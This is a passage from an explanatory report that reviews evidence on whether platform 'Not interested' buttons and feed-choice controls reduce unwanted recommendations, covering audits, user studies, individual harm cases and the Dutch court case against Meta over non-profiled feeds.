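The length of an account's history probably matters for a similar reason. Under the simple tally described earlier, five rejections barely change the estimate for a long-standing user. The results for deleting watch history fit this explanation. Deletion reduced recommendations on the topic by 77% for the Michigan accounts, which had short histories. It prevented only 29% of bad recommendations in Mozilla's experiment, where people removed a few videos from histories that may have gone back years. This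 evidence is indirect, since neither study compared old accounts with new ones.

Mozilla's method could miss part of a button's effect. Suppose someone's recommendations form 200 high-risk pairs, of which 78 turn out to be bad. A button removes half of the bad pairs and half of the others, leaving 100 high-risk pairs, of which 39 are bad. The person now receives half as many bad recommendations, but 39% of the high-risk pairs are bad both before and after, so Mozilla's comparison would show no improvement. The Michigan measure would show the drop, because it measures a topic's share of everything on the homepage.

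This possible weakness may not have had much effect in practice. If the buttons mostly removed the truly similar videos and left the near misses, Mozilla's measure would be closer to the real reduction. But the students labelled pairs that a model had selected for them, so the 11% could be too low.

The accounts in the Michigan audit that pressed "Not interested" watched no videos while doing so. Mozilla's participants used YouTube as they liked, and some may have kept watching the kind of video they had rejected. Liu, Wu and Resnick list this as a possible confound in Mozilla's study, but people in the control group could keep watching too, so the comparison between groups is still fair. Mozilla's study measures the button's effect for people who use YouTube as they normally do, while the audit measures its effect for someone who stops watching.

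In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, renewed watching sometimes brought a rejected topic back. Renewed watching may have lowered Mozilla's figure for YouTube, but that is conjecture.

Liu, Wu and Resnick also point out that Mozilla's participants could still press YouTube's own buttons. This is a more serious problem for the comparison, because someone in the control group who found that "Stop Recommending" did nothing might have used the real "Not interested" button instead. That would have made the control group more like the others and hidden part of the effect. The extension recorded these presses, so Mozilla could check whether this happened. Outsiders would find it harder because, as De Toni and colleagues note, the public YouTube Regrets dataset is aggregated and contains no user profiles.

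The number of presses differed greatly between the studies, which probably explains the largest part of the gap and could explain all of it. Mozilla's choice of pairs may also have contributed, though it is hard to say how much.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control both how often people reject a topic and whether they can keep watching it. Each participant could name a topic she wanted to see less of. A browser extension would then mark recommended videos on that topic as "Not interested" either zero, one, five or twenty times, chosen at random. For half the participants, the extension would also record and hide every recommended video on the topic, so that they could not watch it through their recommendations.

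If repetition explains the gap, one press should have little effect and twenty should have a large effect, even for people who can still see the topic. If watching explains it, the same number of presses should work much better when the extension hides the topic. The researchers could also calculate both Mozilla's measure and the Michigan measure from the same recommendations. A large difference between the results would show that the choice of measure matters. They could also recruit some people with long viewing histories and some with short ones, to check whether established accounts respond more slowly.

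Some participants would keep receiving a topic they had asked to avoid, so the researchers should exclude gambling, dieting and other topics that could do serious harm. They would also have to stop participants from pressing YouTube's own buttons on the chosen topic, or at least record each press.

A trial of this kind is feasible. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a Chrome extension to intercept and rearrange feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, and randomly assigned participants to different versions. It tested new ways of ranking posts, not the platforms' own buttons, but a YouTube trial could use much the same approach. Recruitment would need to allow for many dropouts, since 17,095 people installed that extension and only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Having the extension press the button would avoid the further loss seen in Mozilla's study, where fewer than a third of participants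 rejected even one video.

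## Surveys, interviews and laboratory studies of users

A rejection button can only help people who know it exists. Ordinary users have to find it themselves, whereas the audits used accounts scripted to find it every time, and Mozilla's extension placed an extra button directly on the video.

Liu, Wu and Resnick, the Michigan team that audited YouTube, also surveyed people about its controls. They recruited 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants saw screenshots of four controls and said whether they had known about each one. The team kept the answers of the 274 people who passed three attention checks, and weighted them by age and gender because this group was younger than American YouTube users overall.

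| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.52 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.10 |

The figures for use cover only people who knew about the control and had received recommendations they didn't want, and the ratings come only from those who had used it. Although 44% had not known about "Not interested", 83% of those who knew of it and needed it had tried it. Multiplying the 56% who knew of it by 83% suggests that fewer than half of the people bothered by unwanted videos had ever pressed the button. This estimate is rough, since people with that problem may be more likely to have looked for a solution.

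Poor design may explain some of users' ignorance of the controls. Superbloom's *Dark Patterns in User Controls* describes how a design team working with Mozilla opened a new YouTube account in 2020, mapped the routes to its controls and found loops and dead ends.

Users rated the channel button above "Not interested", the reverse of the audit's result, perhaps because they press it only a few times, as people did in Mozilla's experiment. Its effect may also be easier to check, because people can easily recognise a presenter who comes back, while few would notice that cookery had fallen from a third of their homepage to a fifth. Different people rated each button, and the 88 who rated the channel button had all found a control that most users had missed.

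### Trial and error on YouTube

Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* analyses 2,757 survey responses and five interviews. Mozilla offered the survey to people when they downloaded its RegretsReporter extension, between December 2021 and April 2022, so the answers mostly describe experiences with YouTube's own controls, not with the button Mozilla added.

About 78% of respondents who had tried to influence their recommendations mentioned YouTube's feedback tools or settings, often along with methods of their own. Respondents mentioned avoiding or ignoring certain videos 224 times and using the search bar to steer their recommendations 184 times. Others kept a separate account for some videos, and six tried to avoid hovering the pointer over anything they disliked. One interviewee used to log out of YouTube before watching Super Bowl commercials to keep them from affecting her recommendations.

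Some people avoided videos they wanted to watch. One was afraid that a single click would bring politically extreme recommendations, and another gave up a "guilty pleasure" to keep similar videos out of the feed. An audit that counts unwanted recommendations would record these cases as successes, although the users went without videos they liked.

Among people who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% said that their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% said that they had changed and 23.0% described mixed results. About half had noticed at least some effect, although Mozilla summarises the results using the most common answer, a feeling that the controls do not change recommendations "at all". These shares cannot be generalised to all YouTube users because the respondents were volunteers, and Mozilla assumes that many joined to express their feelings about the platform.

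In the mixed group, 24% said that unwanted videos disappeared at first but later returned. They were only about 5% of everyone who had used the controls, though others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. Another 12% of the mixed group said that blocking a channel worked but similar videos appeared from other channels, as the Michigan audit later found.

One woman told Mozilla that music theory videos had fallen from half of her YouTube homepage to about a sixth, and that she was still rejecting them. An auditor would call this a reduction of two thirds. Mozilla used her answer to illustrate mixed feelings, because she could see that YouTube still treated her as someone who likes music theory. Both descriptions are correct. Only she can say whether a sixth of the page is too much, but her impression is a poor way to measure the actual share.

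### One button, many reasons

For *Why Social Media Users Press “Not Interested”* (2025), Hong, a master's student at the Korean university KAIST, asked 28 people to go through Instagram's list of the posts they had marked "Not interested" and explain each choice. The list let them rely less on memory than if they had been asked about the button in general. All 28 had used the button more than 12 times in the previous year, so they used it much more than most users do.

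Many participants had rejected sexual, violent or discriminatory posts. Others had reasons that nobody could have guessed from the post. One man kept rejecting posts about a particular personality type because it was his former girlfriend's. Another participant, who had applied twice for a scholarship without success, didn't want advice on how to win it. Several cleaned up their recommendations because they worried about what friends, partners or strangers on a train would think if they glanced at the screen.

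Some participants had nothing against the subject of the content they rejected. One who liked dancing rejected dance challenges because there were too many of them. A fan of the dance style waacking rejected a performer whose movements were too powerful for her taste. The participant who liked dancing wanted fewer dance challenges, whereas the unsuccessful scholarship applicant wanted no reminders at all, but the button sends the same signal for both. If Instagram removes the topic completely, it will disappoint the dancer, but if it only reduces the amount, the applicant will keep coming across reminders.

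One participant rejected craft videos because they were too absorbing. The videos left the viewer "mesmerized" and later feeling that the time had been wasted, which resembles the potato-chip model. The long viewing time was the reason for the rejection, so a recommender that counted it as evidence against the rejection would get both signals wrong.

Users also disagree about whether their negative feedback on a post affects anyone else. Hong's participants often chose "Not interested" over "Dislike" or "Report" because they thought it would change only their own feed and would not harm the creator. A woman whom Li and colleagues interviewed in China thought that if many people marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past instead.

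### Why a deliberate skip is easy to misread

Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people, most of them aged 18 to 25, who used Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Twenty-one had pressed "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them to influence what they saw next, and 19 had run a new search for the same purpose. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to another, one of them to let the recommender "cool down". One participant talked loudly about topics she wanted to see, hoping her phone was listening.

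Users' choice of method depended on their purpose. Li and colleagues counted each combination of method and purpose once per person. Users gave explicit feedback in 10 of the 12 cases where they wanted to remove inappropriate material, but used indirect methods in 24 of the 29 cases where they wanted to make a repetitive feed more varied.

The indirect methods are weak because the platform cannot see why a user acted. A user may swipe past a video to refuse it, but the platform records only a short viewing time, and she might instead have seen the video before or reached her bus stop. A user who leaves the app for a week could be protesting or on holiday. If engineers treat behaviour only as evidence of liking, a skip may not count against a topic at all.

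A model that learns from skips still gets little evidence from each one. Suppose a woman skips 90% of videos on topics she wants to stop seeing and 50% of videos on topics she is happy with. One skip then multiplies the odds that she dislikes a topic by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. One press of the button in the earlier Bayes' rule example multiplied those odds by ten, so it takes about four skips to match one press. Each video she doesn't skip divides the odds by five, which cancels nearly three skips. She may believe that she has been refusing the topic for a week when the model has received only weak and contradictory evidence.

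Recommenders also make the opposite mistake, treating something people do for practical reasons as a lasting interest. One of Li and colleagues' participants searched for places to sit an exam and then received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious even though she didn't believe in them. Another had searched many times for the anime series *Haikyuu!!* before moving on to a different one. Her feed remained full of *Haikyuu!!* merchandise even after she had searched for her new favourite.

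### How TikTok users explain what comes back

Users who cannot see how a recommender works develop theories about it. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They’ve Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they could not get rid of. Their theories included the following:

- *A single search.* One man's friend borrowed his phone to look up a health problem, and videos about antibiotics kept appearing from that day on. Another participant thought that one search had shaped her feed for five weeks.
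- *Popularity.* Some videos seemed to reach everybody, whatever their interests.
- *Criticism of the unwanted material.* A woman who disliked misogynistic videos kept receiving clips from people who were attacking them, with the original included.
- *Friends and partners.* People suspected that they were getting what their friends watched.
- *Accidental repeats.* TikTok plays a video in a loop, so a phone left on a table can register many viewings.

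All of these are plausible given how recommenders usually work, but users cannot test them because each person sees only one feed.

Vera and Ghosh use the term "algorithmic persistence" for the experience of being unable to remove unwanted videos despite serious effort. That effort was mostly indirect, with nine of the 14 participants scrolling away quickly and only two using "Not interested", which they had found hard to locate. In the TikTok audit described earlier, skipping kept a topic away less reliably than the button did. The interviews show that people can try hard and fail, but are weak evidence that pressing TikTok's button has no effect.

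Stronger tools also had limits. A participant who was tired of weddings filtered out "marriage", "engaged", "bride" and several related words. Videos with those words disappeared, but others about weddings kept appearing under different hashtags. Another participant wanted to block the creators of videos he disliked. His wife, a creator who shared the account, asked him not to, because the creators were not to blame for TikTok's recommendations.

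The sample would probably make any platform look bad, since the recruitment form asked people to describe videos they consistently tried to avoid, and anyone who had solved the problem by pressing a button once had little reason to reply. Vera and Ghosh accept that 14 interviews cannot establish a general pattern, and suggest testing the idea with automated accounts.

### A woman with health anxiety

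Individual cases can show how badly a failure affects a person, which averages tend to hide. Fundacja Panoptykon's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) reports on a Facebook user in Poland, whom it calls Joanna, who has an anxiety disorder centred on her health. In just under two months in the summer of 2023, Facebook put more than 2,500 "suggested for you" posts in her feed. Of these, 1,416 (56%), an average of 27 a day, were on subjects she had described as toxic. They included stories about young people who had died suddenly and about harmless-looking symptoms that turned out to be cancer.

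For a week, Joanna clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about illness or death. Then she stopped and waited for the number of these posts to fall, but by her account it did not. Yet Meta promises in *User Control* that hiding a post from the Facebook feed will train its systems to show fewer posts like it.

The figure of 1,416 posts covers the whole period. Panoptykon's announcement does not compare the weeks before and after Joanna clicked the button, so the claim that it changed nothing depends on her impression. Someone with health anxiety might well notice every remaining post about cancer and miss a moderate decline. But at 27 posts a day, she would have clicked about 190 times that week. If the number of posts did stay the same, too few clicks is very unlikely to be the reason.

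Piotr Sapiezynski, who led the analysis and later worked on the TikTok audit, offered two explanations. One was that clicking the button is itself a form of engagement. This would mean that Facebook counted a rejection as interest, which cannot be determined from a single user's feed. The other was that Joanna's history still resembled the histories of people who read such posts. This is consistent with how little a few days of rejections change a long history.

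EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021) describes an earlier Panoptykon study of advertisements, which followed a young mother who had lost a parent to cancer and analysed more than 2,000 ads from her Facebook feed over two months. About one in five concerned health. She switched off the health-related interests Facebook had assigned her, and ads aimed at those interests stopped. Facebook then inferred new interests, including "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". The number of disturbing ads varied during the study but had returned almost to its original level by the end.

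These findings are more informative than a general impression, but they come from one person, with no comparison account. Advertisers start and stop campaigns for their own reasons, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. The replacement of one inferred interest with another is harder to dismiss. Removing a label from a profile does little if the system keeps the record of the behaviour that produced it.

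### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

In December 2018 Gillian Brockell, a journalist at The Washington Post, published an open letter to technology companies after her baby was stillborn. She wrote that the companies had noticed her pregnancy but not its end. When baby ads continued to appear, she clicked "I don't want to see this ad" and gave the reason "It's not relevant to me". She was then shown ads for nursing bras and pushchairs, as if she had given birth to a healthy child.

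Brockell concluded that the software had interpreted her answer as news of a birth. That may be right, but advertisers can also estimate a due date and switch to products for newborns on that date, without any click from the mother. Her letter doesn't show which happened, but it does show how little the menu let her express. A woman might choose "Not relevant" because she has already bought a pram, and Brockell had no option that would have told Facebook to stop treating her as a parent at all.

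Rob Goldman, then a Facebook vice-president responsible for advertising, apologised and pointed out that users could hide ads about parenting, though he admitted that the setting needed improvement. The young mother in Panoptykon's first study tried a similar control three years later. When she asked to see fewer ads about parenting, the number fell at first but then rose again, and Facebook added "Parenting" and "Childcare" to the interests that advertisers could use to reach her.

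A temporary reduction is a poor result for a grieving parent, even if it would look respectable in an average over thousands of users. But the public hears about such cases because something went wrong, and parents for whom the setting worked had no reason to write an open letter. These cases are therefore good evidence that a serious failure can happen, but not of how often it does.

### Advice that provokes the opposite choice

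Repeating an unwanted suggestion may also change what a person wants. In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance, the urge to reassert one's freedom when somebody seems to be restricting it. For example, a teenager who had half decided to stay at home may go out because her father told her to stay in.

*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) describes four studies of how consumers choose when advice from an expert or software contradicts their first impression of the options. People who had not asked for the advice tended to choose against it.

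The difference between ignoring advice and reacting against it matters to anyone who designs a recommender. Suppose that 60 of every 100 shoppers would choose a red bicycle over a blue one without advice. If they ignore advice to buy the blue one, 60 will still buy the red. If they react against it, the number might rise to 70, and the advice would have reduced sales of the blue bicycle from 40 to 30. A study of reactance therefore needs a comparison group that receives no advice, to show how many people would have chosen red anyway.

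The finding is a reason to expect that pressing a suggestion on someone who has refused it will backfire, but it doesn't prove this for feeds. The people in these studies were choosing between products and received advice against their inclination, whereas a feed usually shows a user one more video without telling her to do anything. An assistant that recommends a course of action is closer to these studies. Even then, advice that someone has already turned down differs from unwelcome advice given for the first time, and it might provoke a stronger reaction or just weariness.

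Interviews contain hints of both reactance and fatigue. One of Hong's participants sometimes got so frustrated that she wanted to "beat the algorithm" and searched her feed for more posts to reject. That resembles reactance, although it could also be a sensible way to send a stronger signal. The same participant had enjoyed dance challenges until they were everywhere, and said that she would eventually start to dislike even the background music. This is more likely to be fatigue, since nobody had tried to overrule her. Showing something less often should relieve fatigue, but a person who feels overruled may object to seeing it even once.

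### Controls that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people can tell if a control works. They built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared. Some of the settings worked, and others behaved randomly. In two studies, one using interviews and one online, people were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The researchers compared this to the placebo effect.

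People could be misled because they had no easy way to check the result. Someone who moves a slider towards "close friends" doesn't know which posts she would have seen otherwise. Users often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations, whether the settings worked or were random. Some of Mozilla's respondents also blamed themselves when unwanted videos returned, attributing the videos to accidental clicks on clickbait.

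The effect should be weaker where failure is easy to spot. A person who blocks a channel and sees it again the next day knows that something has gone wrong. Users can't check "Not interested" in the same way, because it isn't tied to a particular result. The post vanishes at once, which feels like success, and any effect on later recommendations is hard to judge.

This makes the average rating of 3.42 for YouTube's "Not interested" button hard to interpret. The button may be moderately effective, or users may have rated it partly for the comfort of having a button to press. Low ratings are ambiguous too, because a control can remove most of what a user dislikes and still leave her annoyed by the rest, as with the woman and the music-theory videos.

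The placebo effect may also fade. Mozilla's respondents had plenty of controls, yet many were dissatisfied. They had often used YouTube's buttons repeatedly and watched the results over time, so they had more chances to notice a failure than people trying out an experimental feed. Vaccaro and colleagues asked about the controls on real social media and found that using them made little difference to satisfaction, and that people often resorted to scrolling quickly instead.

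Platforms have an awkward incentive to offer settings that reassure people without changing the feed, because such settings would not reduce engagement. New York alleges that TikTok gave some users a dummy version of its reset tool, which would amount to a comparison of real and dummy versions on a live platform. TikTok disputes the allegation.

People may like having a control even if it does nothing. Researchers can test for this by giving some people a dummy version and asking everyone the same questions afterwards. Mozilla gave its control group a dummy button, but surveyed participants before they had used their buttons. A second survey at the end could have shown whether people with a working button were more satisfied than those with a dummy.

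## Court findings in the Dutch case against Meta

In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to a profiled feed soon after they refused profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer their interests. Users often cannot tell whether a control works, and companies seldom have to explain one that doesn't. A lawsuit can make a company explain the failure and defend its design. Each side can challenge the other's account of how the product behaves, and a judge decides which facts to accept.

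Bits of Freedom chose summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent disputes. The judge's ruling is provisional, so the legal conclusions could change after a full trial. The facts about the apps are more certain, because anyone with a phone could check whether Instagram kept a setting.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Three of its articles mattered in the case, according to CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*:

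- **Article 25** bans designs that mislead users or wear down their choices, often called dark patterns.
- **Article 27(3)** requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred way of ordering content, directly and easily, on the screen where the content appears.
- **Article 38** requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling.

Facebook and Instagram are very large platforms under the DSA, so they must offer a non-profiled feed. Smaller platforms do not have to, but DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) advises all platforms to assume that they must keep a user's choice of recommender. The law firm also points to the DSA's definition of dark patterns, which covers practices that impair free choice "either on purpose or in effect". A court can therefore find a dark pattern without proof that the company meant to manipulate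 anyone.

### A choice that the apps forgot

Meta has offered a chronological feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the summons, describes how hard it was to find and keep. On Instagram for Android, users had to guess that the logo concealed a menu. On Facebook, the option was in a separate part of the app.

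Users who found the chronological feed had to select it again each time they reopened the app. They also had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages. If they sorted one post's comments by date, the next post's comments still appeared in the profiled order. A user who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the chronological feed more than 3,600 times a year, not counting the times they switched back after reading messages.

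*Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator in April 2025, before Bits of Freedom went to court. The Dutch government then fell, and new elections followed on 29 October. In *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom says the group could not wait for the European Commission to decide.

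On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled mostly in its favour. The judge examined each screen separately because Article 27(3) concerns the place where people see the content.

| Screen | Could users easily reach a non-profiled option? |
|---|---|
| Instagram home page, iPhone and website | Yes |
| Instagram home page, Android | No, the switch was behind the logo |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | No, the switch was hidden or appeared only after a swipe |
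| Facebook home page | No, users had to go through a menu |
| Facebook Reels | No, there was no such option |
| Comments on both platforms | Yes |

The court did not accept a search page as a substitute for a non-profiled version of Facebook Reels. It gave Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs both services in Europe, two weeks to fix the screens that did not meet the legal requirements. Meta also had to keep users' choice of feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. It would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it did not fully comply, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands and continued to apply after the election.

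### Why the court called it a dark pattern

The court reasoned that a user who selects a non-profiled feed has probably thought about it, because doing so takes a deliberate step. Moving from the home page to Reels or closing the app is not a decision to reverse that choice. Meta was therefore cancelling a considered decision that the user had done nothing to withdraw.

People who wanted to keep the chronological feed had to choose it again every time they used the platform normally. The court found it plausible that this causes choice fatigue, where people tire of repeating a decision and may give up on it. It considered this a significant interference with users' autonomy, and therefore a dark pattern under Article 25.

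The court also relied on the wording of Article 27(3). Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* explains that the judge thought having to choose "again and again" did not fit the text. A Dutch government note on the official publications site Officiële bekendmakingen summarises the court's conclusion that a preference must by definition last until the user changes it. Platforms often leave unclear how long a rejection lasts, or limit it to a few days as Threads does, but the court gave a definite answer for preferences under Article 27(3).

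Keeping a user's choice indefinitely can cause problems if the user forgets making it. A football fan might switch to the chronological feed to follow a match, then wonder for weeks why Instagram had become dull. But the court also required a visible switch on the same screen, so she could correct the mistake in seconds. Under Meta's old design, people who wanted the chronological feed permanently had no comparable fix.

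There is less evidence for choice fatigue itself. The court judged it plausible from the way the apps worked, and the published accounts of the ruling include no measurement of how many people had given up choosing their feed. An experiment could compare how many users still use the chronological feed after a month in two groups, one whose choice persists and one whose choice resets. Researchers would also have to ask the second group which feed they wanted, since some might have changed their minds.

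The court also valued autonomy for a political reason. It connected the choice of a recommender with the freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to elections. Bits of Freedom explains the old design commercially, saying that Meta can show more targeted advertising in the profiled feed. That motive is credible, but the court's finding does not depend on it.

### Meta's defence

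Meta argued that any measures should end with the election, since the urgency would then be over. It also argued that it could not comply within two weeks, because the orders required radical changes that would take at least six to twelve months.

Fabbri considers these arguments inconsistent and concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all. Together they would have left the order without effect, because the election was 27 days after the ruling. But lawyers often offer a court alternative arguments in case one fails, so the arguments are weak evidence of what Meta intended.

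The argument about feasibility partly succeeded. Meta asked the appeal judges for more time, saying that the changes affected the core of its systems and that it had to test them, check them against privacy and security rules, and get approval from Apple and Google. It now expected to finish by 31 January 2026. Bits of Freedom had argued that two weeks were enough, noting that X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already saved such settings and that Instagram's own website had an accessible switch.

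In its interim ruling of 28 October 2025 (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, and it suspended the orders until 31 December. Dutch users therefore still had the old design when they voted on 29 October, although the election had been the main reason for bringing the case so quickly.

Meta reported that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling. That was half the shortest period it had said it needed, but far longer than Bits of Freedom had proposed. The appeal judges later acknowledged that the original two-week deadline had been unrealistic.

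Meta's other main objection was that the European Commission and other regulators, not courts in individual countries, should decide such questions. It warned that the ruling threatened the EU's single market. Zenger replied that courts, national regulators and the Commission have parallel powers and none takes precedence.

Fabbri agrees that Meta's objection is legally unsound, though it points to a real drawback of going to a national court. Bits of Freedom got a decision within a week and a half, but only for the Netherlands. The ruling did not give users in Belgium the setting that Dutch users gained, even though the same law protects both. The Commission could remove the difference by explaining what Article 27(3) requires, but according to Fabbri it has issued no official interpretation.

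### The appeal and the users left waiting

Shortly before the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its more fundamental objections. In its judgment of 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) recorded that Meta still disagreed with the finding that it had broken the law, but would contest it in separate, full proceedings. A Bits of Freedom spokesperson quoted in Welingelichte Kringen's *Meta trekt tijdlijn-bezwaren in, aanpassingen mogelijk blijvend* therefore went too far in saying that Meta no longer disputed its duty to remember users' choices. A Meta spokesperson also said that the company was confident it complied with the DSA, according to TechRider.ro's *Meta, obligată să schimbe feed-ul pe Facebook și Instagram*, which relays a Reuters report.

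The appeal therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. Meta argued that the case was no longer urgent after the election. The judges disagreed, because the claims were meant to end a continuing breach and protect people's freedom to gather information, which matters at any time.

About 4% of users would not receive the changes until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing technical faults. According to the summons, Facebook had about 9.9 million Dutch users and Instagram 8.2 million. If 4% of them were affected, that would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram. The judges noted that a small percentage could still be a significant number of people, and refused to give Meta more time.

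The court also doubled the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, the old limit would have covered only 50 days. If the incomplete release counted as a failure to comply from 1 January, Meta would have reached that limit on 19 February, several weeks before it expected to finish, and would have faced no further penalties for delay. The new limit moved that date to 10 April. The judgment did not settle whether Meta actually owed penalties for this period.

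Bits of Freedom lost several of its claims:

- *A clearer switch on Instagram.* It argued that people would not understand the small "v" beside "For You". The appeal judges thought that users would recognise it as a common sign for a drop-down menu.
- *Labels and pop-ups.* The first court refused to make Meta mark screens as "Profiled", show pop-ups or disclose more about how its recommenders work.
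- *A much higher penalty.* Bits of Freedom asked for a limit of €100 million, ten times what it got.
- *Orders against other Meta companies.* The first court dismissed the claims against the American parent and the Dutch sales office, and the appeal court refused to bring them back into the case.

Neither court decided whether Meta could make the chronological feed less useful than the profiled one. Bits of Freedom had complained that people who chose the chronological feed lost direct access to functions such as messages, but it attached no specific demand to this complaint, so the judges left it aside. Fabbri writes that the first court agreed with all of the group's arguments, but the appeal judgment contradicts him on this point. The question matters for any right to refuse because a platform could remember a user's choice and still make it so inconvenient that she reverses it.

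### Checking whether Meta complied

Bits of Freedom spent months testing the apps after the changes. In its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, published on 26 August 2026, Zenger describes problems similar to those researchers face when auditing a platform from outside. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users slightly different versions of the same screen to find out which worked best. When a tester saw the wrong interface, she could not tell whether it was an experiment, a fault or a failure to comply.

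Zenger concluded that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders. According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*, Dutch users can keep a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. The group was still discussing with Meta whether the company had met every deadline.

Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri warns that a ruling for Meta could allow it to restore the old design. The full proceedings that Meta announced would examine the dispute more thoroughly and lead to a final judgment, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Dwangsommen voor Meta tot 10 miljoen euro voor aanpassing Facebook en Instagram*. By early December 2026, no Supreme Court ruling or judgment in those proceedings had been reported.

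It is also unclear how many people want the choice the rulings protect, and DLA Piper and Fabbri both wonder whether users will take it up. If only a few do, the order would still matter, because the old design failed the people who had already chosen the chronological feed. But most people would still depend on the controls inside the profiled feed.

### The Commission's case on addictive design

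The European Commission is investigating the profiled feed itself, and on 10 July 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram breach the DSA through addictive design (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The features at issue are endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission believes these put people into an "autopilot mode" and encourage compulsive use. This resembles the potato-chip model, in which System 1 keeps the user watching.

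The Commission relied on Meta's internal data and risk reports, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the risks or done enough to reduce them. Users could easily dismiss reminders to take a break, for example, and parents needed time and technical skill to use the parental controls. It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

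Meta disputes the European Commission's findings. Its spokesperson said they do not properly take account of Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit its use to 15 minutes a day (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). These measures answer part of the criticism about children, but the Commission is also concerned about vulnerable adults.

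Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the basis for the Commission's decision contestable and its significance largely strategic and symbolic. The Commission's findings are also less firm than the facts in the Dutch case, because they depend on a judgement about how design affects people's minds and Meta can still examine the evidence and reply before the final decision. If Meta loses, the fine could reach 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is more than $12 billion and roughly a thousand times the Dutch limit.

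The case was still open at the start of December. On 30 November the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on a different matter, as described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. They will make it easier to report illegal posts and challenge decisions to remove content, but they do not affect how the feed responds to a rejection. The Commission is separately investigating Meta's platforms for "rabbit hole" effects on children. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design* notes that the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February.

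A recommender optimised less for engagement might give more weight to what users reject. But the Commission's announcement does not require that, and Meta could also comply by favouring posts from friends or showing less of everything that keeps people scrolling.

### Refusing profiling and refusing a topic

The Dutch orders protect a user who rejects profiling, but they do not make "Not interested" work for someone who stays in the profiled feed. A woman who wants cookery videos from strangers but no weight-loss videos has to choose between a profiled feed that may keep showing weight-loss videos after she rejects them and a feed that shows only accounts she follows. The feed of followed accounts would probably have helped Joanna, the Polish user with health anxiety, because the posts that distressed her were Facebook's suggestions. But it would also have removed every suggestion she liked,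 and it would still have shown her friends' posts about illness.

The Commission treats switching to a non-profiled recommender and giving explicit feedback as different controls. In a 2025 call for tenders quoted by Fabbri, it sought research on how often people do each of these or change other settings. Meta's newer plain-language controls belong with explicit feedback because they adjust the profiled feed without turning profiling off.

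The court's reasoning about Article 25 might still extend to "Not interested". A platform that brings back a rejected topic without any action by the user seems to undo a deliberate choice in the way the court criticised. But a judge would first have to interpret the vague label "Not interested", whereas it is immediately clear whether an app has kept a user's choice of feed.

The Amsterdam court held that users do not withdraw a choice by moving around an app. It did not have to decide whether they withdraw one by watching a video, which is the harder question the TikTok audit raised.

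None of the rulings or findings applies these articles to AI assistants. According to the summons, the DSA defines a recommender system as one that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its interface. An assistant built into Instagram that suggests posts would come closer to this definition than one that answers questions in a private conversation. Even if the articles did apply, the Dutch ruling would most readily support a personalisation setting that stays as the user left it, and a user who had told an assistant to stop suggesting a diet would need a different rule.

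## Tests of AI assistants that remember their users

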